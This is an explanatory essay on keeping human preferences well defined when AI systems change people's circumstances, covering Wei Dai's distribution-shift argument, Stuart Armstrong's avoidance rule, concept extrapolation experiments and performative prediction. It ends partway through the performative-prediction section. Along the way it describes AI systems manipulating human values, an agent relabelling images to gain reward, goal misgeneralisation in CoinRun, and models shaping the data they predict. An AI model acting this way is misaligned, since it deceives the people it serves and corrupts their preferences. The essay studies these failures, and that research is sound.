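# Preserving well-defined human preferences when AI systems change the environment they act in

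## What it means for a preference to be undefined

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. "Values" is a loose word, so most of the technical work uses preferences instead, which a machine can handle. A preference is which of two options a person would rather have. A system learns a person's preferences from what they choose or say, then acts to satisfy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the dominant practice in the field and criticises it at length.

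People form their preferences in the circumstances they have lived in. An AI system can change those circumstances into ones nobody has lived in, where people's existing preferences may not determine which outcomes they favor. This problem gets worse as systems become more capable.

Suppose a woman treasures a box of letters from her late mother, and a company offers her new letters written by a system trained on her mother's correspondence. Does she want the new letters?

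She may have believed for years that nobody should put words in the mouths of the dead. In that case she has a preference (no letters) that the system has not learned. This is an unknown preference, and the system could learn it by asking her one question.

Or she says no, the company sends free samples anyway, and after six months she looks forward to the new letters more than she cares about the old ones. This is a changed preference. She could rank the options before and still can, but her ranking is different, partly because of the system.

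Or she looks at the offer and finds that what she cares about doesn't determine whether she wants it. She loved her mother's turns of phrase, and she also loved that her mother had sat down and written to her. Every letter had both, so she never had to ask which mattered. The new letters have only the phrasing. Her preference is undefined if her current values neither rank the options nor determine how to rank them.

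The words "nor settle how to rank them" are an important part of that definition, because many people have no ready opinion on something but do have a way of reaching one that they would stand by. If the woman would want to go by whatever her sister thinks is right, her preference is unknown rather than undefined, because an answer already exists and somebody only has to find it.

Undefined preferences are also much harder to study than changed ones. A researcher can detect a changed preference by comparing a person's earlier and later rankings. Someone with an undefined preference will usually still choose something if pressed, and that choice looks the same in the data as one that reflects a defined preference.

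### How a preference can fail to be defined

A preference is most plainly undefined when a person's preferences are incomplete. Decision theorists call preferences complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedoms. These options are good and bad in such different ways that the person may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap.

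Slightly improving one option distinguishes a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. If this person valued the two countries equally, a slightly better salary abroad would be enough to make them leave. If they still cannot choose with the better salary, they did not value the two equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as empirical evidence that people have such gaps.

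Gaps are awkward for AI systems because of how these systems usually store preferences. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, standing in for how good it is. The worth of a whole course of events is then the sum of the numbers along the way:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the situation at each step and a is the action the agent takes in it. The system uses the reward function to work out a policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Given any two numbers, either they are equal or one is bigger, so a reward function ranks every pair of options, including the pairs that the person does not rank. A system that learns a reward function from the woman's behaviour will assign some number to the new letters whether or not she has a preference about them, and it will act on that number.

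Watching her more closely would not help much. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, described a known impossibility result that any behaviour fits basically any reward function unless we make further assumptions about how the person plans. If Shah picks an apple over an orange, he might like apples and be good at getting what he likes, or he might like oranges and be extremely bad at it. If we cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite from behaviour alone, we can hardly distinguish it from the lack of a preference. Other formats can leave some pairs of options unranked, for example by keeping a separate number for each kind of value or a range in place of a single number.

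A preference can also be undefined because the concept behind it breaks down. Shah's example in the interview is a future in which people exist as software and can easily copy themselves. If we apply the egalitarian principle of one person, one vote to the copies, someone can make millions of copies of themselves and decide every election. Shah thinks this outcome is bad but probably implied by our current values, and adds that we just haven't thought it through. Until now "one person" has meant one body, one life history and one set of interests, all at once. With copying, these no longer always occur together, and the principle doesn't specify which of them entitles someone to a vote. The letters example has the same structure, as do the more distant situations that Stuart Armstrong has described. The migrant's case is different, since the migrant may understand both countries perfectly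 well and still have no ranking of them.

Psychologists came to the idea of undefined preferences through experiments on choice. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, where one bet had a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. When asked to choose, people tended to take the safer bet, but when asked to name a price, many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it, and that the form of the question affects the preference they construct. Preferences seem even less settled in new situations. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people facing unfamiliar cases and thought experiments often resolve their conflicts inconsistently, depending on the circumstances,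 the people around them and how the issue is presented.

Wording can also change someone's answer when their preference is well defined, because they may misread a badly phrased question. A reasonable check is to show the person both phrasings and both of their answers. If they say that one answer was a slip, their preference was already defined. If they cannot say which answer reflects what they want, it was probably undefined.

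In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of decisions, a person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as honesty, kindness and safety, then trades those evaluations off to form a single ranking where possible, and then decides. The migrant can evaluate the options but gets stuck on the trade-off. The citizen among the copies gets stuck earlier, at the evaluation, because the concept of a person no longer applies cleanly. The people with the bets do reach a ranking, but it changes with how they were asked.

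### Wei Dai's argument

Machine-learning researchers have long worried about distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a judgement or model was formed and those to which people later apply it. A model that learned to recognise cows from photographs of them in green fields may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Changes in the world can cause the shift, and so can the system's own actions. Researchers have worked out formal definitions for shifts that the system causes.

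Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, applied the idea to people in a short forum post, "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (GreaterWrong, 16 December 2018). Machine-learning systems tend to do badly under distribution shift and on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to fool the model, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be exempt. If they aren't, even an "aligned" AI, one that sincerely tries to do what its users want, could cause this kind of failure. It could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development can't keep up and their values "no longer apply or give essentially random answers."

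That last possibility is about undefined preferences, while the rest of Dai's list is mostly about changed ones. A helpful AI could invent options that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, such as stronger versions of addictive games and social media. While trying to find out what people like most, it could in effect search for adversarial examples to their values. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. Dai's second problem, deliberate manipulation by other people's AIs, also concerns changed preferences. He thinks attackers have the advantage because it is easy to check whether a target has accepted the new values but hard to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

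Dai grants that new technology would cause some of this without AI, but he claims that AI, by default, will speed up the technology faster than anyone learns to handle it safely. He offers no experiments, and in a later comment he said he would love to see empirical evidence on how large the problem is. The post argues by analogy, so its conclusion depends on how well the analogy holds.

In the comment thread, one researcher asked what the comparison adds to the fact, which few would dispute, that people behave badly on some inputs. Dai answered that it had changed his estimate of how many such inputs there are. He used to think human judgement was sound except in rare edge cases, but now thought people behave sensibly only on a small, hard-to-define set of inputs.

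Shah, replying in the same thread, thought the analogy weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and know something about what they know, so they should be able to notice when a case is strange. He fully expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but was not convinced that the same holds for explicit reasoning. He later added that explicit reasoning has coped well with environments far from the one humans evolved in. Current models, by contrast, are fooled by adversarial examples that are very close to their training data.

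Dai answered that explicit reasoning may converge on correct judgements given enough time and friendly discussion, but is often wrong in the short and even the medium run. Perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach correct judgements this way. Dai saw persuasive bad arguments as the adversarial examples for reasoning. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree, but both can err in the same direction, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Shah agreed on balance but still thought the case was less obvious for reasoning than for intuition.

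The part of Dai's answer that matters most for undefined preferences is his bracketed remark that even when people notice they are confused about their values, it isn't clear what the safe thing to do is. Shah makes a good point about detection, but the woman with the letters can see that the offer is unlike anything she has faced before and still not know whether to accept it.

Another weakness in the analogy is that people go on learning throughout their lives. *Against most AI risk analogies*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains this objection to a similar comparison, in which humans are trained in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" in the modern one. The objection also counts against any picture of human values as a frozen model. But it doesn't resolve Dai's worry about speed, and arguably sharpens it. If people can extend their values to new situations by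 living in them for a while, then what matters is whether the situations arrive faster than people can learn.

### Would reflection settle it?

Maybe none of these preferences is really undefined, and the woman just hasn't thought about them enough. With time, information and a friend to talk to, she will settle on an option. On this view, she preferred that option all along, and the system hadn't identified her preference.

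A commenter in Dai's thread argued something similar. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that any later persuasion would work by changing beliefs about the facts. Choosing between education and healthcare is also hard, but mainly because nobody can predict the results. Dai replied that values seem to apply to our mental models of the world, so we can't evaluate a situation that is too alien for us to model. Being unable to evaluate two options differs from finding them equally good.

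Shah described the same disagreement in the Future of Life Institute interview. One view is that each person has an enormous long-term utility function (a score for whole futures) that fixes what they would value in every environment, though they know very little of it. The other is that people have narrow values suited to the present, which will evolve. He thinks the two views differ mainly in what they mean by "values", and that in everyday speech people mean the narrow kind. The reflection objection works only if "values" means the long-term utility function.

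It also needs reflection to have one result. Philosophers usually describe idealised preferences as those a person would have with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and enough time. Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions are themselves preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, and that people could reasonably hold others. Some feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life. Suppose the woman could either think the offer over for a month without reading any new letters, or read ten and see how she feels. The month would lead her to refuse, and the ten letters would lead her to accept. If her values favour one of these methods, her preference was only unknown. If they favour neither, "what she would want on reflection" has two answers and she has no basis for picking one.

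Choosing who does the reflecting is also a problem. In a companion post, Dai proposed that AI systems learn from idealised humans kept in safe, familiar surroundings with their basic needs met. Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of alignment research, that in many circumstances he would trust real people with something at stake more than idealised people reasoning from afar.

Nobody has measured this, but the objection is probably right about many cases and wrong about some.

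One could test whether a preference is defined by having similar people reflect on the same new offer in several sensible ways. Similar answers across the methods would suggest that the preference was defined, while answers that consistently varied with the method would suggest that it wasn't.

If the objection is right in every case, the problem becomes one of learning. The system should stay uncertain, ask, and wait. Its caution is temporary, because a new situation becomes safe to enter once people have thought it through. The system must not act before they have done so or make changes that they can't undo. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a paradise in which everyone is permanently on recreational drugs without side effects, where it seems unlikely that anyone would stop to check whether this was what they had wanted.

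If the objection fails even in some cases, then in those cases the system's question, including its wording, timing and any samples provided, helps create the preference that the system then records and satisfies. Asking more carefully would not remove this influence, so the system would have to either keep people out of such situations or leave them to decide how their new preferences are formed.

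## Stuart Armstrong's rule: avoid situations where values stop making sense

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI systems should, by default, keep people out of situations where their values stop making sense. He set out this rule in a short 2019 forum post, *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, as part of a larger plan for combining a person's many partial preferences into a single utility function. The experiments that later grew out of this work provide limited evidence about the rule, because they deal with unknown preferences, while the post is about undefined ones.

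### The rule and its exceptions

Armstrong calls a situation distant if it is morally far from our own, however near or far it is in space or time. He thinks ancient China is more distant than Star Wars, even for people who live in China now.

Armstrong says that in situations far from those we know, the parts of a value's "web of connotations" no longer occur together. Slavery has always meant force, misery, stolen labour and people who would leave if they could. Someone who hates slavery hates all of this together and has never had to work out how much each part matters. Suppose somebody creates a race of beings who love to serve. The force and misery are gone, but the word "slavery" still seems to apply, and our hatred of slavery gives us at best a weak idea of what to think. Some related preferences survive, since we would still be sure that we didn't want to be slaves ourselves.

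Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, describes a less exotic case, in which an AI system might be so persuasive that a pleasant ten-minute chat with it amounts to brainwashing. Most people object to brainwashing, but hardly anyone objects to such a chat between people who disagree. We approve of these chats partly because no human can rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes, and nobody has had to say how much our approval depends on that. The chat with the AI changes the preferences of the person who has it, but everyone else's view of whether such chats are acceptable may be undefined.

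Armstrong separates the question of what to do with willing slaves once they exist from the question of whether to create them. Once they exist, there is no point in freeing them. Similarly, if people are going to eat an animal anyway, they gain nothing by choosing one that objects over Douglas Adams's cow, which recommends its own liver to diners. The longer-term questions are harder, such as whether we should alter the beings so that they want freedom, and whether manipulating them into wanting it would be any better. We avoid all of these questions if nobody creates the beings. Robots without consciousness could do the work, and meat grown in a vat could replace the cow.

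Armstrong adds an axiom, A. When the connotations of a strong preference no longer go together, the system automatically penalizes the situation and starts by treating it as bad. The people whose values the system is working out may not share this view, and Armstrong admits that adding the axiom overrides their preferences to some extent.

The penalty is a default, meant to decide the matter only where nothing else does. A person's other preferences or meta-preferences can outweigh it. Armstrong thinks the traditional connotations of sexuality have already broken down and those of gender are breaking down, but people could have had a meta-preference for respecting whatever they came to think on reflection, in which case the penalty shouldn't prevent the change. But Armstrong says that preferences about distant situations are usually weak, so even a modest penalty could outweigh them most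 of the time, and he doesn't say in the post how large it should be.

A companion post, *Models of preferences in distant situations*, gives a reason to doubt that we can simply ask people now what they would want in the distant situation. A rich man who would spend rather than save if he became poor may say today that he would save, but he is making that judgement while rich. Or he may say that he would get his personal accountant to draw up a plan for poor people, in which case he hasn't understood what being poor involves.

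### The rule in numbers

Armstrong gave a formal version later in 2019, in *Toy model piece #3*. Each world in the model is defined by the number of people smiling, n, from 0 to 100, and by whether it contains art (b = 1) or chocolate (b = 0), which gives 202 possible worlds. If the AI system does nothing, the world will have art and 45 people smiling. The 11 worlds with art and 40 to 50 people smiling count as close, and the other 191 count as distant.

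The person prefers more smiles to fewer, but only among the close worlds. Armstrong turns this into a score:

Û₃(n, b) = n/5 − 9 for close worlds, and 0 for all the others

The 0 for distant worlds, which the person doesn't rank, falls in the middle of the range. As a result, five close worlds score higher than the distant ones and five score lower. To keep the system close to home, Armstrong adds a second score that rewards closeness as such:

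Û₄(n, b) = 1 for close worlds, and −11/191 (about −0.058) for all the others

| World | Û₃ | Û₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art, 40 people smiling | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Art, 45 people smiling (default) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Art, 50 people smiling | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Every distant world | 0 | −0.058 | −0.058 |

Every close world now scores higher than every distant one, though the worst close world is only 0.058 ahead of the best distant one. Armstrong calls this "a close-run thing" and suggests scaling the penalty differently, since the penalty isn't really one of the person's preferences.

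The margin is thin because each score is scaled to have a maximum of 1 and an average of 0 over all the worlds. When distant worlds greatly outnumber close ones, their scores need to be only slightly negative to balance the eleven 1s. With a million distant worlds, each would score −0.000011 and the margin would almost vanish. A realistic system would have far more than a million to consider.

For a system that takes the best option, this matters most when things have already gone badly. If the system can reach 50 smiles with art, it scores 2, and no distant world scores close to that. If the best it can do is 40 smiles, even a small extra reason to like chocolate, such as one worth 0.1, would make it choose a distant world.

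The toy model also has an abrupt cutoff. A world with art and 51 people smiling scores −0.058, the same as a world of chocolate where nobody smiles, although the concept of a smile doesn't change at 51. The model penalises distance from the default rather than the broken connotations that Axiom A penalises, and many unfamiliar worlds raise no moral puzzle. To apply the axiom itself, a system would need some way to detect that a value's usual connotations no longer held.

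### Overrated options

One commenter on *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* thought A was more of a theorem than an axiom. A system that is good at maximising will bring about whatever situation it rates highest. If it badly overrates one situation out of many, it will choose that one, whereas badly underrating one only makes it miss an opportunity. The system should therefore err towards a low rating when it is in doubt.

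Suppose a system can carry out a familiar plan worth 8, which it rates correctly, or one of four unfamiliar plans, each worth 5. It rates each unfamiliar plan either 6 too high or 6 too low, independently and with equal probability, so each is rated 11 or −1. The system picks the familiar plan only if it underrates all four of the others, which happens one time in 16. Otherwise it picks a plan rated 11 and gets 5. On average it gets about 5.2, when it could have had 8 every time. If we subtract 4 from the rating of each unfamiliar plan, none of them can be rated above 7, so the system always picks the familiar plan and gets 8.

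More options make this worse. With ten unfamiliar plans instead of four, the system would choose an overrated one in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. A more capable system can come up with more plans, so it is more likely to make this mistake.

The commenter added that the penalty "dissolves" if the system keeps a probability distribution over the value of each option instead of a single estimate. In the example, if the system accounted for unfamiliar plans being worth 5 and for how far off its ratings tend to be, it would value a plan rated 11 at 5 without needing a separate rule. Armstrong said he would think about it. When someone asked him again four years later, he said he believed he agreed.

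The argument works well for unknown preferences, but it's less clear that it covers the case of willing slaves. The system can only overrate a plan if the plan has some true value, which in the example was 5. If nobody's values determine how good a world with willing slaves would be, there is no true value to overestimate. If long reflection wouldn't settle the question either, axiom A needs another justification. Armstrong's is that we should be prudent about our values.

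### Does the rule just protect the status quo?

Armstrong acknowledges that the rule adds status quo bias. A commenter examined this bias with the reversal heuristic, a test for whether people oppose a change only because it is a change. Under this heuristic, people who would also reject a change in the opposite direction should explain why the current state happens to be exactly right.

The commenter imagined a world where everyone is happier than we are because their desires are fully compatible, but where nobody can conceive of liberty or prestige. The commenter found it ambiguous whether we should change those people to be like us, or change ourselves to be like them. The commenter agreed that some status quo bias was justified, but was still confused because the reversal heuristic seems to count against it. Taken to an extreme, wouldn't the rule allow only changes that leave nobody worse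 off?

Armstrong replied that the rule locks in people's moral starting point but leaves the world free to change, including in ways that leave some people worse off. He gives present values a special place because he is trying to work out what a particular person values at a particular time. He also pointed out that we might prefer that the willing slaves never exist, yet not want to change them once they do. This answers part of the objection well, because altering someone who already exists is not the reverse of creating them. It doesn't help much when the change is to ourselves.

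Another commenter asked about a wizard who brainwashes an existing person into willing slavery. Most people would want to undo the spell. Armstrong answered that the victim had preferences about their future self, which undoing the spell partly satisfies. On this view, the spell changed a preference, and the earlier one still carries some weight. The commenter replied that people also have preferences about their descendants and other sentient beings, and asked why those deserve less respect. If they deserve as much, then many people's values already oppose willing slavery, and for those people the preference was never undefined.

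History gives a stronger reason to worry about the status quo. In a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP, *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*), Armstrong described one of his favourite examples of moral progress, the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. In 1776 a voter was typically a man with property and a household, so women's suffrage separated voting from traits that usually went with it. A system that applied axiom A to the values of 1776 would at first have penalised women's suffrage. It would have dropped the penalty only if people at the time cared enough about following the principle to its conclusion, and many didn't.

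### Penalties and ordinary uncertainty

Armstrong returned to penalties in 2021, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it hard. Armstrong compared two ways of dealing with this when a system isn't sure what people value.

He sorts the things that might matter into groups. Some are ordinary goods (v₁), where more is better. Some may be necessities (v₂), such as the existence of conscious minds, without which the ordinary goods count for nothing. Others (v₃) are disastrous if they go negative, with suffering as his example. The system knows the candidates in each group but not which of them really matter. Under any one hypothesis about that, the value of a world is:

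U = (sum of the v₁) × (product of the H(v₂)) − (sum of the e^(−v₃))

Here H(v₂) is 1 if the necessity is present and 0 if it isn't, so losing a single real necessity reduces the value of all the ordinary goods to zero. A Bayesian system maximises the average of U over all the hypotheses. The conservative alternative is to maximise the lowest U that any hypothesis gives.

Suppose there are ten candidate necessities and only two are real. If the system sacrifices one candidate, there is a one in five chance that it destroys a real necessity. A system that maximizes the Bayesian average therefore multiplies the ordinary goods by 0.8, and would make the sacrifice if those goods rose by more than 25% in return. The conservative system treats every candidate as real, so it refuses the trade.

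Armstrong shows that the conservative system can also behave terribly, although refusing sounds safer, especially if the candidate necessity is conscious minds. If one candidate is already missing, the lowest U does not depend on the ordinary goods at all. The system would then give up almost all of those goods for a minuscule chance of restoring the missing candidate, even if that candidate probably never mattered.

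Armstrong concludes, though he says he hasn't fully proven it, that any good argument for extra caution contains information about how bad some problem is and how much we should give up to avoid it. We can then include that information in the Bayesian average. On this view, a penalty on distant situations is fine if it reflects something we know about them, and it then becomes part of ordinary uncertainty. But *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an earlier reply to Armstrong, came from someone who had made a similar claim and had since decided that Bayesian uncertainty doesn't fully solve the problem.

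A commenter gave a case where worst-case thinking does seem right. If an opponent has hidden landmines along your possible routes, you have to plan for the worst arrangement, because the opponent will have chosen the positions most likely to hit you. The manipulative AIs that Wei Dai worried about would be opponents of this kind.

Armstrong acknowledges that averaging over hypotheses about human values doesn't help if all of them leave out the same variable. For example, if a system's values include only world GDP and human survival, no weighting of the two will account for happiness. The avoidance rule could help here, since a system that stays near familiar situations is less likely to push an omitted variable to an extreme. Armstrong instead wanted systems to be able to add missing variables as they learned more.

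### From avoiding to extending

In 2020 Armstrong started using the term "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal. His formal definition can also be used to detect it. When a system moves to a more detailed picture of the world, it looks for new versions of its reward function that agree with the old one in every situation the old picture covered. If several reasonably natural versions agree there but disagree elsewhere, the reward function has splintered.

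The woman with her mother's letters is a simple case. Let p be 1 if a letter has her mother's phrasing and w be 1 if her mother wrote it, and suppose she values a letter at:

V = a × p + (1 − a) × w

For every letter in the box, p and w are both 1, so V is 1 whatever a is. A new letter from the company has p = 1 and w = 0, so its value is a. The system can't infer a from the letters in the box, and more letters from her mother wouldn't help. This is why many extrapolations can fit a person's past equally well.

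Sometimes there is only one sensible extension of a concept. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At other times there are several, as with the old idea of temperature, which became both a relation between energy and entropy in physics and a description of how hot a day feels.

In *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define concept extrapolation as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. They argue that an aligned AI would need this ability. They call it value extrapolation when people's values depend on the concept.

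Armstrong never dropped the avoidance rule, and in 2020 he still thought that we needn't work out the ethics of a willing slave race if we never build one. In the interview he discussed a hypothetical in which Neanderthals had survived and might not value some of the things that human rights protect. He suggested that one response to such cases is not to create them. But avoidance isn't enough when an ambiguous situation also offers large benefits, as imperfect brain emulation might. He doesn't think penalising side effects instead would help, because the concept of a side effect splinters too.

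### Happy faces and coins

Armstrong's group at the company Aligned AI first tried concept extrapolation on images. In the training set, every picture of a smiling person had "happy" written on it and every picture of an unsmiling person had "sad". In the story behind the experiment, an AI system earns reward for "happy" pictures and then gains the ability to change the text, so it can produce pictures of unsmiling people with "happy" written on them. Until then the text and the expression had always matched, so the reward could have been for either. The system's new ability lets it separate the two, a small example of self-caused distribution shift.

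The group published a benchmark in which the system must detect that the two features no longer occur together and produce several possible interpretations of its reward. Armstrong describes the task in the AXRP interview but gives no scores.

Filan assumed there were two candidate features, the face and the text, but Armstrong replied that this is a human judgement. He gave a simpler task, in which a handwritten zero above another zero is labelled "zero" and a one above a one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a system could do the task using only the upper left curve of one of the zeros, and there are hundreds of features like that. The unlabelled pictures the system sees later narrow them down. If many show zeros above ones, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but a different distinction becomes useful if they show digits whose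 left and right halves don't match.

Other researchers had worked on similar methods. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn train a set of hypotheses that all fit the labelled data but make different predictions on new data, then use extra information, such as a few new labels, to choose one. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* finds these methods "highly sensitive" to how the data are distributed. This fits Armstrong's point about the digits. It's also a practical weakness, because a system may never consider the right interpretation if it hasn't seen the cases that would reveal it.

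CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents tended to run skilfully past it to the end of the level. The agents had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

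Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to fix this without giving the agent any rewards in the new levels. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins. An algorithm called ACE compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent then maximised the average of the two. For another version, the researchers planned to show a person one typical picture for each goal and let the person pick. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps on the coin goal, using its own estimate of the reward.

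| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement because they compare each trained agent with the random one (a gain of 16.20 percentage points against 3.63). The direct gain over the standard agent is 12.6 points, and the prudent version achieved half of that without any human choice. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper has no score for an agent trained with real rewards on moved coins, so it's hard to know how many of those levels were simply difficult. The ACE agent also practiced on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent didn't, and that could explain some of the gain. It can't easily explain all of it, since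 in one level the ACE agent goes back for a coin that the standard agent ignores. ACE is proprietary and the company ran the test itself, so an independent replication would be very useful.

CoinRun has an easier fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level if the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of it. But this works only if someone can supply examples in which the two goals require different behavior.

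Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, focus on complete correlations, where no labelled example breaks the pattern. They point out that most earlier work dealt with incomplete correlations. When the correlation is complete, the data leave the correct generalisation "fundamentally underspecified", so they learn a set of concepts that selectively disagree instead of a single concept.

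All of these experiments involve unknown preferences. The researchers knew they wanted the coin, and the agent had to find that out. If we showed the woman a letter in her mother's phrasing and a letter her mother had actually written, and asked which she had valued all along, we would be asking her the question she was already stuck on.

### Who chooses?

Armstrong recognised in 2020 that more human feedback helps when preferences are unknown but isn't enough when they are undefined. In that case, the system needs some other way to resolve the ambiguity.

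In the AXRP interview, Armstrong calls asking a human a stopgap for current systems. He thinks the bigger challenge is getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates. If a system is deciding between making videos of happy people and making actual people happy, the harder problem is already solved, because anyone can tell it which one we meant. That seems right when preferences are unknown. But when they are undefined, people can see all the candidates and still be unable to choose.

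His other suggestions include using an idealised form of human feedback, relying on people's meta-preferences, and combining the candidates cautiously. The cautious combination relies on diminishing returns. He thinks that for most people the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined, but that few of the possible answers lead to a world without art or a world without people. Suppose a society has 10 units of resources to divide between art and health, and no settled view of how to trade them off. A plain average treats 5 and 5 the same as 9 and 1. If the system adds the natural logarithms instead, an equal split scores 3.2, a split of 9 and 1 scores 2.2, and giving everything to one side is infinitely bad, so the system preserves some of both.

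This fails when the candidates are opposites. In Filan's example, one extrapolation of his preferences is that he always wants a high bank balance. Another is that he wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Both fit everything he has done so far, but because the blockchain keeps getting longer, they will eventually call for opposite balances.

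Armstrong answered that people's values don't suddenly flip for no reason, and that someone with such a preference would show signs of it. Filan agreed that the flip was absurd but asked how a system would rule it out. Armstrong suggested that strange extrapolations would cancel out, since for each one that gives something less weight, another gives it more. Filan pointed out that if you average a preference with its exact opposite, you get zero and stop caring about anything. Armstrong finally appealed to simplicity, to the fact that other human values don't behave this way, and to people's meta-preferences against it.

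These are sensible reasons, but somebody has to build them into the system. In the same conversation, Armstrong said that a programmer who writes a filter that treats list articles as clickbait is making a value judgement, perhaps without noticing. Armstrong expects the rules for extrapolating values to contain many judgements like that. The system's designers will therefore have made some of the choice before any user is asked, by deciding which extrapolations count as natural and how to combine them.

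Armstrong's favourite historical example is the start of the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but the issue had never come up before, and people hadn't decided whether a president could prevent it. Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it. Lincoln claimed war powers and fought. Both positions extended the existing precedents, which didn't determine who was correct.

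## Performative prediction: defining distribution shift when the system causes it

Armstrong's rule depends on knowing how far a situation is from the ones people are used to. Machine learning researchers usually define such a distance by comparing a model's training data with the data it receives after deployment. If the two have different probability distributions, there is distribution shift. This comparison works well for a weather model, because forecasts don't change the weather, but badly for a model whose outputs affect the people it makes predictions about.

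The deployment data don't exist until someone chooses a model to deploy, and each model would produce different data. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang) gives the example of a lender. Applicants with a high predicted risk get loans at higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. If another model predicted a lower risk for the same people, they would get loans at lower interest and fewer of them would default. The applicants are the same in both cases, but the relationship between their features and their repayments is different. So the lender can only compare its training data with the data that a particular model would produce.

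The usual definition also doesn't cover shifts that have already happened. If the lender retrains its model on fresh data every year, its predictions may eventually match the actual defaults. The training data then look just like the deployment data, so by the usual definition there is no shift, even though the model may be causing many of the defaults.

Economists were the first to study this problem. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If we plot the prediction along the bottom of a square, from 0 to 1, and the resulting outcome up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right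 edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction.

### A model that changes its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought this idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

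PR(θ) = the average of loss(z, θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears in both places, a model can achieve low risk either by predicting well or by making the data easier to predict.

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data it would itself produce.

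Suppose a video service predicts that every user will watch θ minutes of news videos a week. When θ is higher, the service gives news more room on the screen, so people watch more. Average viewing is 10 + 0.5θ minutes, and the loss is half the squared error.

If the service starts with θ = 0, people watch 10 minutes on average, so retraining gives θ = 10. But deploying 10 raises the average to 15. The next rounds of retraining give 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and the prediction approaches 20. At 20 the average is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so the model is stable.

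Each round before that starts with an error that the service caused. When it deploys θ = 10, its predictions are off by 5 minutes on average, which adds ½ × 5² = 12.5 to the loss. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that the extra loss grows with the square of the predictions' influence on outcomes, and with the average squared difference between the old model's predictions and the new one's. It disappears only if the predictions have no influence or the two models make the same predictions.

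### When retraining settles down

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and his co-authors call this the sensitivity, ε. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing the model by some amount moves the data by at most ε times that amount:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance you would have to move the outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. In the video example, ε is 0.5 if only the average changes.

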